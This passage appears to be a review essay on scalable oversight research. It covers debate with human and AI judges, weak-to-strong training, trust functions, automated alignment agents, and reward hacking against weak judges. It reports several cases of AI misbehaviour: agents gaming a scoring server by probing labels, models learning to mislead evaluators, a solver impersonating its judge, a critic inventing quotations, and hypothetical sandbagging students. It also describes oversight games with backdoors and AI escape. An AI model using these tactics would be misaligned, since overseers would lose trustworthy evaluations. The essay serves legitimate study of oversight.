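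The main debate result is weaker than it looks. The debate group began below 50 percent, probably partly by bad luck, so some of its rise may be a drift back toward chance, and there was no control group that answered twice without reading anything. People guessing at random would match or beat the debate group's final score of 53 out of 92 about one time in eleven. The nine-point gap between the final debate and consultancy scores could also easily be due to chance.

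Participants in two other groups also read debates, and discussed them only afterwards. Adding them to the main group gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent. Of these, 58 switched to the right claim and 25 switched away from it, which would be very unlikely if debate had no effect. About ten points is probably a better estimate of the improvement than the headline figure of 16.

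### What the judges believed beforehand

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that debate would ideally have a judge with no prior opinion, because people favor evidence for what they already believe. Carro and colleagues instead made prior opinions part of the design. Before showing participants any specific claims, they asked about the general topic, for example whether humans had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs, and dropped some participants at random where one side was too large. The experiment needed enough people in both groups to test whether debate corrects people who start out wrong and whether it misleads people who start out right.

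In the main debate group, the 47 people with a true general belief went from 62 to 70 percent, and the 45 with a false one went from 20 to 44 percent. The overall gain therefore depends on the mix. If four-fifths of the judges had held the true belief, the same changes would have produced a gain of about 12 points instead of 16. (The consultancy group was less balanced, with 48 people on the true side and 32 on the false one.)

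The researchers also tested whether a debate taught people things they could apply to other questions. Another 89 participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, someone who learned from a debate about American flight bans that supersonic airliners had existed should find it easier to answer a question about a crash involving one. Participants' accuracy was 58.4 percent, compared with 50.6 percent on the question they answered before the debate, but this difference could be due to chance.

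Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores in the two debate groups as a sign that the benefit transfers. The evidence is weak, because the true difference between the groups could be as much as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. The claims were also designed to suit this test, because the debaters had to argue in line with the true or false general belief throughout. In most expert work, such as surgery, finding that an expert was wrong about one case is much weaker evidence about the next.

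### Several judges instead of one

Combining judges' votes raised accuracy further. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right 62.5 percent of the time. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy was 65.3 percent, up from 45.8 percent before the debates.

This is roughly what we would expect if the three judges erred independently. If each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability $3p^2-2p^3$, which is 63 percent at $p=0.59$. Voting therefore helps when the judges are usually right and hurts when they are usually wrong. The advantage of weighting by confidence was only two groups out of 72, so it needs a larger test.

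Talking over the debate in small groups did not improve participants' accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, though their confidence rose. Confidence reported straight after a debate was still of some use. Judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time, but only about 28 percent of judgments were that confident. A principal might act on those judgments and send the rest to someone else.

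### AI models as judges

Most of the weaker AI models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges gained little or nothing from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Using seven copies of a model instead of three did not reliably help, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

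The comparison with people is not quite fair. The larger models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so they started at around 85 percent accuracy or higher and had little room to improve. To create judges that were wrong, the researchers told models to hold false beliefs, and a model may have been following that instruction rather than weighing the arguments. When half the assigned beliefs were true and half were false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50 to 60 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's hardly changed. Still, the results show that a developer can't assume a procedure that helps people will also help the AI model that replaces them.

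Human judges' false beliefs would matter more if someone trained a model on their verdicts. Debate corrected many people who had started with a false general belief, but as a group they still chose the false claim 56 percent of the time afterward. They would therefore have rewarded the wrong answer more often than the right one, and adding more judges with the same belief wouldn't help. The model might also discover other ways to win, since Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that the way a side presents its case can sway human judges whether or not that side is right.

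## Experiments in which a weak model labels data for a stronger one

The experiments with human judges almost never changed the agent. To find out whether a weak principal can durably improve a stronger agent, researchers have to train the agent on the principal's judgments and then test it without the principal. So far, they have mostly used a small AI model as the principal and a much larger one as the agent.

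### How the experiments work

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual design at OpenAI, which first released the work in 2023. It has five steps:

1. The researchers train a small model on examples with correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
3. The researchers train a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels. Nothing tells it which labels are wrong.
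4. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, called the ceiling, estimates the best the student could do.
5. They test all three models on new questions with known answers.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's score}}.$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 percent of the questions correctly, the student 75 percent, and the model trained on correct labels 80 percent. The student has closed 15 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied every one of its supervisor's answers would score 60 percent and have a PGR of zero, and one that scored lower would have a negative PGR.

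To reach 75 percent, the student must correctly answer questions that the supervisor gets wrong, and these must make up at least 15 percent of all questions, even though the student's labels all came from the supervisor. But PGR measures only the share of the gap that the student closes, so it would also be 0.75 if the supervisor scored 78 percent, the student 79.5 percent, and the ceiling were 80 percent.

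### What OpenAI found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tested three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modeling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

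Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. In chess, the PGR could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the weakest supervisors. In reward modeling, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the models were fairly close in size. This result was the most discouraging because developers use reward models to score chatbots' answers during training.

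The researchers got much better results on the language tasks by adding a "confidence loss", which trains the student partly on its own answers. Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 70 percent chance of being true, and the student gives it 40 percent. Ordinary training would pull the student up toward 70. The confidence loss first rounds the student's 40 percent down to zero, meaning "false", and then averages this with the supervisor's 70. With equal weights the target is 35 percent, so the student moves slightly further from the supervisor.

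This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. It helps only if the student is usually right when the two models disagree, since it also strengthens the student's mistakes. It made small students slightly worse and hurt performance on some sets of questions.

Other methods helped on the other tasks, though no method worked on every task. In chess, results improved when the weak model trained a slightly stronger one, which trained a stronger one still, and so on up to the largest. This made little difference on the language tasks and none in reward modeling. In reward modeling, letting the student first read the chatbot conversations without ratings raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

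EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with openly available models. The student, Llama 3 8B, has about 16 times as many weights as the supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B. The student did better than the supervisor on all 21 sets of questions that left room for improvement, so the basic effect seems robust.

EleutherAI had less success improving on ordinary training. The confidence loss beat it on 16 of the 21 sets, but the average gain was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's own results also show little benefit from this loss for models of about this size. EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its own training data, and discarding the tenth of the labels that least fitted patterns in the student's internal activity, but neither method helped consistently. The group suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already draw out nearly everything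 the student knows about these tasks. If so, only better labels could close any remaining gap.

### Which mistakes the student copies

A student trained on weak labels can get worse with more training. When the gap between the models was wide, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall before the student had finished one pass through the data, because it had started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 0.15, but they needed ground truth to find that point. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites large experiments with language models in which adding more of the supervisor's labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

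The type of mistake in the labels matters as much as the number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different patterns of errors. In one set the errors were random, and in another they fell on the longest questions. PGR varied greatly between the sets. In a simpler test, a student that could reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly did hardly any better than the supervisor, while a student trained on labels with the same number of random mistakes did much better. This agrees with the learning theory, in which only random errors cancel out.

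The more accurate of two supervisors may therefore be the worse teacher. The careless valuer of the four identical houses had an average squared error of 150, but her student's was 25. A second valuer who overprices every house by 10,000 dollars has a smaller error, 100, but her student learns to overprice by the same amount, so its error is also 100.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for students that learn linearly. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also show that choosing reliably between supervisors requires some correct answers, however much unlabeled data is available. In the housing example, one student would price every house at 205,000 dollars and the other at 210,000, and one sale would be needed, and enough, to show which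 was closer. Li and Cai find that the number of correct labels needed is often small. Large language models don't learn linearly, so the proof doesn't cover them directly, but OpenAI's experiments with equally accurate labels suggest that they have the same problem.

Students can also end up worse than their supervisors when the data shift, so that the examples at one stage differ in kind from those at another. For instance, a supervisor trained on film reviews might have to label reviews of medical equipment. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that ordinary weak-to-strong training often produced students worse than their supervisors under these conditions. Their remedy, RAVEN, gives the student several supervisors and learns how much weight to put on each. It did over 30 percent better than the alternatives on shifted data.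 RAVEN tended to give the most weight to the most accurate supervisors, which suggests that accuracy can still be a useful guide in practice, though not a guarantee.

### Using only the labels that are probably right

Another way to deal with a weak supervisor's mistakes is to predict which labels are wrong and leave them out. *Trust Functions* does this with a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict whether each answer is right. The researchers train the network on the supervisor's attempts at questions with known answers. They then use it to score the supervisor's answers to new questions, and train the student only on the highest-scoring ones.

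The results for one student, Qwen3-14B, show how well this can work. Its supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, is less than a twentieth of its size. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Student's training | Multiple-choice questions | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 0 |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 86.0 | 38.1 |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 87.1 | 44.1 |
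| Correct labels | 87.0 | 39.9 |
| *(Supervisor's own score)* | 52.6 | 6.9 |

Training with trust functions matched or beat training on correct labels in six of eight model pairs on multiple-choice questions, five of eight in chess, and half of the tests on competition mathematics. It sometimes did much worse. In chess, one student from a different model family scored 41.2 percent with a trust function and 52.9 percent with correct labels.

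The student that beat ground truth in chess did so mostly because of the puzzles it trained on, and only slightly because of the labels. The trust function tends to choose easier puzzles. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6 percent, almost as high as before. In the few cases where the supervisor's move differed from the official one, a chess program often rated the supervisor's move better.

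The multiple-choice results also show a weakness in PGR. The untrained student already scored far above the supervisor, so it would have a PGR of 0.78 before learning anything from the supervisor. Training on random weak labels would raise this to 0.97. *Trust Functions* avoids the problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score. Random weak labels produced 87 percent of the improvement that correct labels did, and the trust function produced about 101 percent.

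The method needs known answers to a related set of questions. A network trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and tested on others scored a right answer higher than a wrong one about 92 percent of the time. When the researchers trained the network on chess and tested it on multiple-choice questions, this fell to 56 percent, slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A principal could use the same approach if she had a record of where her judgment had been right, but she couldn't assume that it would work for a new kind of work.

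A student may also learn from the difference between two weak models. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the next-word predictions of a small model and an even smaller one. Suppose the better model gives "therefore" odds of 3 to 1 over "however", and the worse one gives it odds of 3 to 2. The better model's odds are twice as high, so the method doubles the student's own odds on "therefore" and trains the student toward those new odds rather than toward either weak model's predictions.

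An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way improved from 17.0 to 23.0 percent on competition mathematics, although the two models supervising it scored only 14.9 and 1.7 percent. Its score on programming tasks rose by about one point. Yu and colleagues report a much larger gain in mathematics, to 51.8 percent, when a different small model supervised the student. But reinforcement learning had already raised that supervisor's score to 48.8 percent, far above the student's starting score, so it wasn't a weak supervisor in mathematics.

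### Claude agents work on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had done much better than its own researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with a weak one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the work, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the same kind of task on which OpenAI's students had recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

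Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could write and run code, read the others' findings on a shared forum, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

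The comparison favors the agents, which started with the researchers' code and worked more hours. The two researchers had 112 hours between them if they worked eight hours a day. But the agents' extra hours cost only 22 dollars each.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept only the half of the labels that best fitted patterns in the student's internal activity, and reached 0.75. EleutherAI had tried something similar without success, although it discarded far fewer labels and worked on different tasks. Its suggestion that ordinary training already draws out nearly everything doesn't hold in general.

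The human researchers helped by giving each agent a different but vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each example gets. Without this, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking those methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

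The methods didn't always work on new tasks. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which was still about double the best human result. The second-best had 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses from before training, which were poor for code.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, which could be chance. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw out Sonnet's own preferences well enough for the method to use them. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary but gives its PGR as 0.78 in the technical report, so the method that reached 0.97 may not have been tested this way.

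A more basic problem is that the agents had indirect access to ground truth. They never saw the correct labels, but the server used those labels to calculate each PGR, and the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked. They could keep whatever raised the score, even if the gain was luck. A principal supervising work that nobody can check would have no such server. The score of 0.97 shows that good training methods exist for these models, but not that anyone could have found them without correct answers. The results in mathematics and code are better evidence, because the researchers applied methods the agents had already developed on another task, although they adjusted some settings.

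Some agents also found ways to get a high score without using the weak supervisor. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student always choose it. In the coding task, an agent ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others worked out individual labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic found these entries and disqualified them. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was extremely strict.

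In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later used similar agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all of them, but this work also relied on public tests to score each attempt.

### Does the student learn anything new?

The improvement in these experiments lasts, since the student does better afterward with no supervisor present. It seems to come mostly from elicitation. Burns and colleagues describe the supervisor's job as drawing out what the student already knows, and they found that their largest models often did nearly as well after seeing five correct examples as after full training. Five examples are enough to show a model what the task is but too few to teach it much about the subject.

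The chess results in *Trust Functions* also look like elicitation. The untrained student scored zero, largely because it often failed to write a valid move. It reached 38 percent after training on labels from a supervisor that was right only 7 percent of the time. The supervisor probably taught it how to give an answer, while most of the student's chess ability came from pretraining.

Some abilities can be drawn out without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples. A program searched for a set of labels that contained no contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked correct, and in which the model could predict each label from the others. On two tasks, checking mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well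 as training on correct ones.

The method failed when the researchers invented a preference that the model couldn't have guessed. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the model did no better than chance at picking it. Similarly, a surgeon can't tell from expertise alone whether a patient would accept a higher risk in exchange for a smaller operation. The patient has to say so, and a less expert principal can likewise teach an agent about the principal's own preferences.

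Elicitation can also bring out a concept other than the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels, or only labels for much easier questions. When the task was to identify factually correct political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods also did worse on mathematics problems when the question mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions. No method reliably overcame these difficulties. A principal without access to the correct answers might see only that the labels were consistent and miss the mistake.

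### Would human supervisors get the same results?

A large model may copy a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's, because pretraining makes it good at predicting what people will say but doesn't train it to predict small models. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, but they warn that this may not be true with human supervisors.

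They tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" This made the supervisor's labels trivial to predict. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to almost zero. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.05. The student behaved like the engineer in Prendergast's model, who reports his own measurement until he learns what his boss expects to hear.

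A little evidence comes from real people. Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked five people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right 60 percent of the time on the test questions, but only 54 percent on the 48 pairs meant to instruct the model. A large model reached 80 percent with correct labels or with labels it produced itself, but did considerably worse with the human labels. Since those labels were hardly better than chance, the result doesn't show what a moderately competent person could achieve. Burns and colleagues suggest a better test, in which people label examples in fields outside their own expertise.

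### What if the student doesn't cooperate?

None of these students deliberately held back its ability. The training would do little to discourage a student that did, because it rewards agreement with the supervisor whether or not the supervisor is right. As EleutherAI points out, weak-to-strong training works only when the student isn't too good at matching the supervisor's labels. A student that could produce the right answers but tended to give the answers its supervisor would give would learn to repeat the supervisor's mistakes, and it would score better on the training objective than one that gave its own best answers.

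A student could also give right answers on the questions its supervisor can check and worse ones elsewhere. It would agree with the supervisor wherever she was confident, but so would a good student, so she couldn't tell them apart by that agreement.

Even the researchers' measure, PGR, is reliable only if the student cooperates. They estimate the ceiling by training a copy of the student on correct labels, and if that copy also performed below its ability, their estimate would be too low. In the first example, the supervisor scored 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling model 80, for a PGR of 0.75. If the ceiling model could have scored 95 percent, the student would have recovered only 15 points of a 35-point gap, for a PGR of 0.43, but the researchers would still calculate 0.75.

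## Experiments in which a weak judge rewards a stronger model

Unlike a supervisor who labels examples before training starts, a judge who scores the student's own answers can make mistakes throughout training. This gives reward hacking time to develop, because the student keeps changing its answers and can stumble on a kind of wrong answer that the judge reliably accepts.

### How a good judge can produce bad answers

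Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, 49 percent are plainly wrong, and 1 percent are wrong but contain a trick that impresses the judge. The judge accepts 80 percent of the right answers, 30 percent of the plainly wrong ones, and 95 percent of those with a trick. Each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

| Rounds of training | Answers accepted (%) | Answers right (%) | Tricks (%) |
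|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 50 | 1 |
| 5 | 80 | 95 | 4 |
| 10 | 82 | 90 | 10 |
| 20 | 86 | 62 | 38 |
| 30 | 92 | 22 | 78 |

The judge is fairly good at the start, accepting 80 percent of right answers and only 31 percent of wrong ones. If she had labeled a fixed set of the model's original answers, one in a hundred would have contained the trick, but with repeated training it spreads to most answers. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a principal who sees only that rate cannot tell that she should have stopped after five rounds.

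Gao and colleagues measured this pattern at OpenAI in 2023. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized a language model against the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

### Learning to convince people

People might notice tricks that fool a reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using two language models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

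People were too expensive to use during training, so the researchers used substitutes. They scored answers to the questions with reward models trained on people's earlier ratings. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. These evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, earned more when they were right, and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

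| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors before (%) | Evaluators' errors after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | +9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Questions, ratings for this task | +6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

The models hardly became more accurate. After one kind of training, people judging between two possible answers were right less than half the time. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The other model wrote programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but were still partly wrong. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

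The evaluators had the passage in front of them, so they lacked time more than knowledge, and they would probably have caught more errors in an hour. More time wouldn't solve the problem for a principal who lacks the expertise. The models were also small, even for 2024. Still, nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception, and a method that had detected deliberately planted faults in code almost perfectly did no better than chance on these programs.

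Since then, researchers have tried to protect the judge by training a second model to argue against the first. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters made judges significantly more accurate, which earlier attempts had not done. The debaters argued for assigned answers, and half of those answers were wrong, so the experiment tested whether the judge improved, not whether the model became better at the task.

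### Google DeepMind's debate experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) tests whether a critic keeps the agent honest during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers used competition mathematics, where they could check every answer. The agent was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The judge could solve 67 percent of the held-out problems itself. The agent began slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

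The researchers trained the agent in three ways:

- *Judge alone.* The agent writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The share of favorable votes is the agent's reward.
- *Judge and critic.* Before the judge votes, the same model, with different instructions, writes a short critique of the solution. If the solver's reward is 0.75, the critic's is 0.25. Training improves the model in both roles.
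- *Checked answers.* A program compares the final answer with the correct one. This estimates the best that the agent could do.

With the judge alone, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. Training on checked answers produced an accuracy of 77.3 percent.

The critic therefore closed 45 percent of the gap between rewards from the judge alone and rewards from checked answers. Measured from the judge's own 67 percent, as in the experiments with weak labels, the PGR is about 0.56 for the judge alone and 0.76 with the critic. An unaided weak judge thus made the agent clearly better than the judge, provided someone with the correct answers stopped training at the right moment. The critic's main benefit is that it makes the timing of that stop matter much less.

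The two-point difference between the peaks is less secure. It comes from three training runs with the judge alone and four with the critic, and only one run used checked answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent probability that the critic's peak is really higher, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

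The agent trained with only the judge learned a crude tactic of writing comments into its solutions in which it posed as the judge or the critic. It did this about 90 percent of the time when training was 30 percent complete, and nearly always by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Agents trained with a critic didn't learn to impersonate the judge or critic, though they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

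Such tricks may be easier to learn than mathematics. The agent's gains in reward carried over to new problems better when the reward came from the judge than when it came from checked answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a weakness in the judge is much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil the agent's work on many others.

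Several other ways of protecting the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the agent learned to fool it even faster. Making the agent write in short numbered steps also made the problem worse. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the agent worked no better than having no critic.

### When the critic fools the judge

The critic also earns its reward by persuading the judge, so training can teach it to win without finding real faults. In early runs with no limit on length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. The researchers then penalized critiques above 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and this restored the balance. They think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge's weaknesses unless something restrains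 it. But with a length limit, a critic may be unable to explain a subtle mistake in 100 words.

Even with the limit, the critic became less honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, the reward had overridden those instructions, and the critic rarely conceded anything, quibbling instead over points such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

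The same thing happened, with a better result, when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It learned during training to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test, because an instruction may be easier to override than an aim the model acquired in training.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critic did learn to exploit the judge. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the critic won with spurious objections and the reward hacking got worse during training, yet the solver's accuracy still rose. Both can happen because, as in the learning models, right answers become more common as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. But a principal who relied on the verdicts of a judge swayed by spurious objections could reject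 a lot of good work.

The experiments also differed in difficulty. Wells and colleagues' solver could already handle most of its problems, and the judge could already assess most solutions, so neither had much room to improve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken their solver by limiting its reasoning. Google used harder problems and more capable models.

The Google researchers also tested a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before it voted and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. With no critic, the agent fooled this judge sooner than the normal one. A critique helped, and letting the agent reply to it helped more. With both, the agent became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and one critique. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, so a longer debate seems to make up for some weakness in the judge.

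The critic routinely invented quotations from the solver or falsely accused it of misreading the problem, and the solver replied in capital letters. Although neither side argued entirely honestly, the weakened judge assessed solutions better after hearing both.

Part of the difficulty may be that the judge doesn't reliably recognize a good point. In a further test, the researchers trained the critic alone, using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. Either would be a problem for Christiano's argument that a principal only has to recognize a fault when somebody shows it to her.

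### When a critic helps the judge

Whether a critic helps seems to depend on both the critic and the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and the weaker one judged whether it was right. They then added a critic, another copy of the stronger model, which could agree or disagree with the answer. They didn't train any of the models, so the experiment shows only whether the judge would have given better rewards with a critic.

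The critic helped in three of the five pairs. On a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, the judge's score rose by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. It rose by 7 to 14 points, depending on the instructions, for the stronger of the two Qwen pairs. The critic made no detectable difference in the weaker Qwen pair or in a pair of OpenAI's open models.

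Elasky and colleagues found that where the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from the critic.

The judge also had to check what the critic told it. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairs it nearly always had, with or without a critic. OpenAI's smaller model worked through the problem in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It summarized the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The experiment had only five pairs, and the same two met neither condition, so it can't show which condition matters more.

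These results also qualify Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at finding them, yet in two of those pairs the critic was useless. An adviser that checks answers better than it finds them helps a principal only if it also checks them better than she does.

In the successful pairs, the critic mainly helped the judge accept fewer wrong answers, lowering the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a correct one.

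Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Adding rebuttals changed few verdicts and didn't improve the judge's score. A reply is more useful when the critic may be lying, as in Google's experiment, where a reply did help the weakened judge. The Google agent had trained for a long time to win the judge's votes, and its critic had learned to bluff.

The judges in the successful pairs ended up almost exactly as accurate as their critics. This suggests that they mostly adopted the critic's verdict, which worked because the critic was free to give its actual assessment. The result is weaker evidence about critics that would benefit from misleading the judge.

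*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces debate with collaboration. Two models that disagree try to find the exact point in dispute, and either may change its position. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after such a discussion and 49.2 percent after a standard debate. But when the two models reach agreement, the judge usually accepts their answer. Jiang and colleagues show that the result then depends mainly on the two models and hardly at all on the judge. They assume that both models are sincere, so the method improves advice from honest experts but gives the principal little protection from dishonest ones.

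### What happens as the gap widens

Google's judge was not far behind its agent. It could solve 67 percent of the problems, and the best-trained agent solved 77 percent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens when the gap is much wider. They had language models of many strengths play four games, in each of which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

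- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, an auditor inspects a program for a fault that another model may have hidden.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story about a fictional company.

The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role in each game. If the opponent's rating is $d$ points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

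$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}.$$

This is 50 percent when the ratings are equal and 9 percent when they differ by 400 points. They then plotted these ratings against each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, as a rough measure of general ability.

Results varied widely across the games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attacker more than the auditor because more capable attackers produced working backdoors more often, though those backdoors were no better hidden.

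A principal much less capable than an agent could try to oversee it in stages, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose that overseeing is easier than evading, so that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and that each point of general ability is worth a point in the oversight game. An overseer then has an even chance against an opponent 400 points abler. With one intermediate model, each of the two stages succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With four stages, the chance that all succeed falls back to 52 percent. If overseeing gives no such advantage, adding one intermediate model lowers the chance of success from 9 percent to 6 percent.

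Engels and colleagues applied this reasoning to their measured ratings. For an opponent 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and with the best number of stages, they estimated success rates of 51.7 percent in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. In Debate, a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The estimated rates fell further as the gap grew.

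These are projections from fitted lines, not observations of a chain of models overseeing one another, and they assume that failures at different stages are independent. The opponents were instructed to misbehave, and the games involved no training. An opponent that had practiced against a particular overseer, as Google's agent did, might do better than projected.

### Weak critics of stronger models

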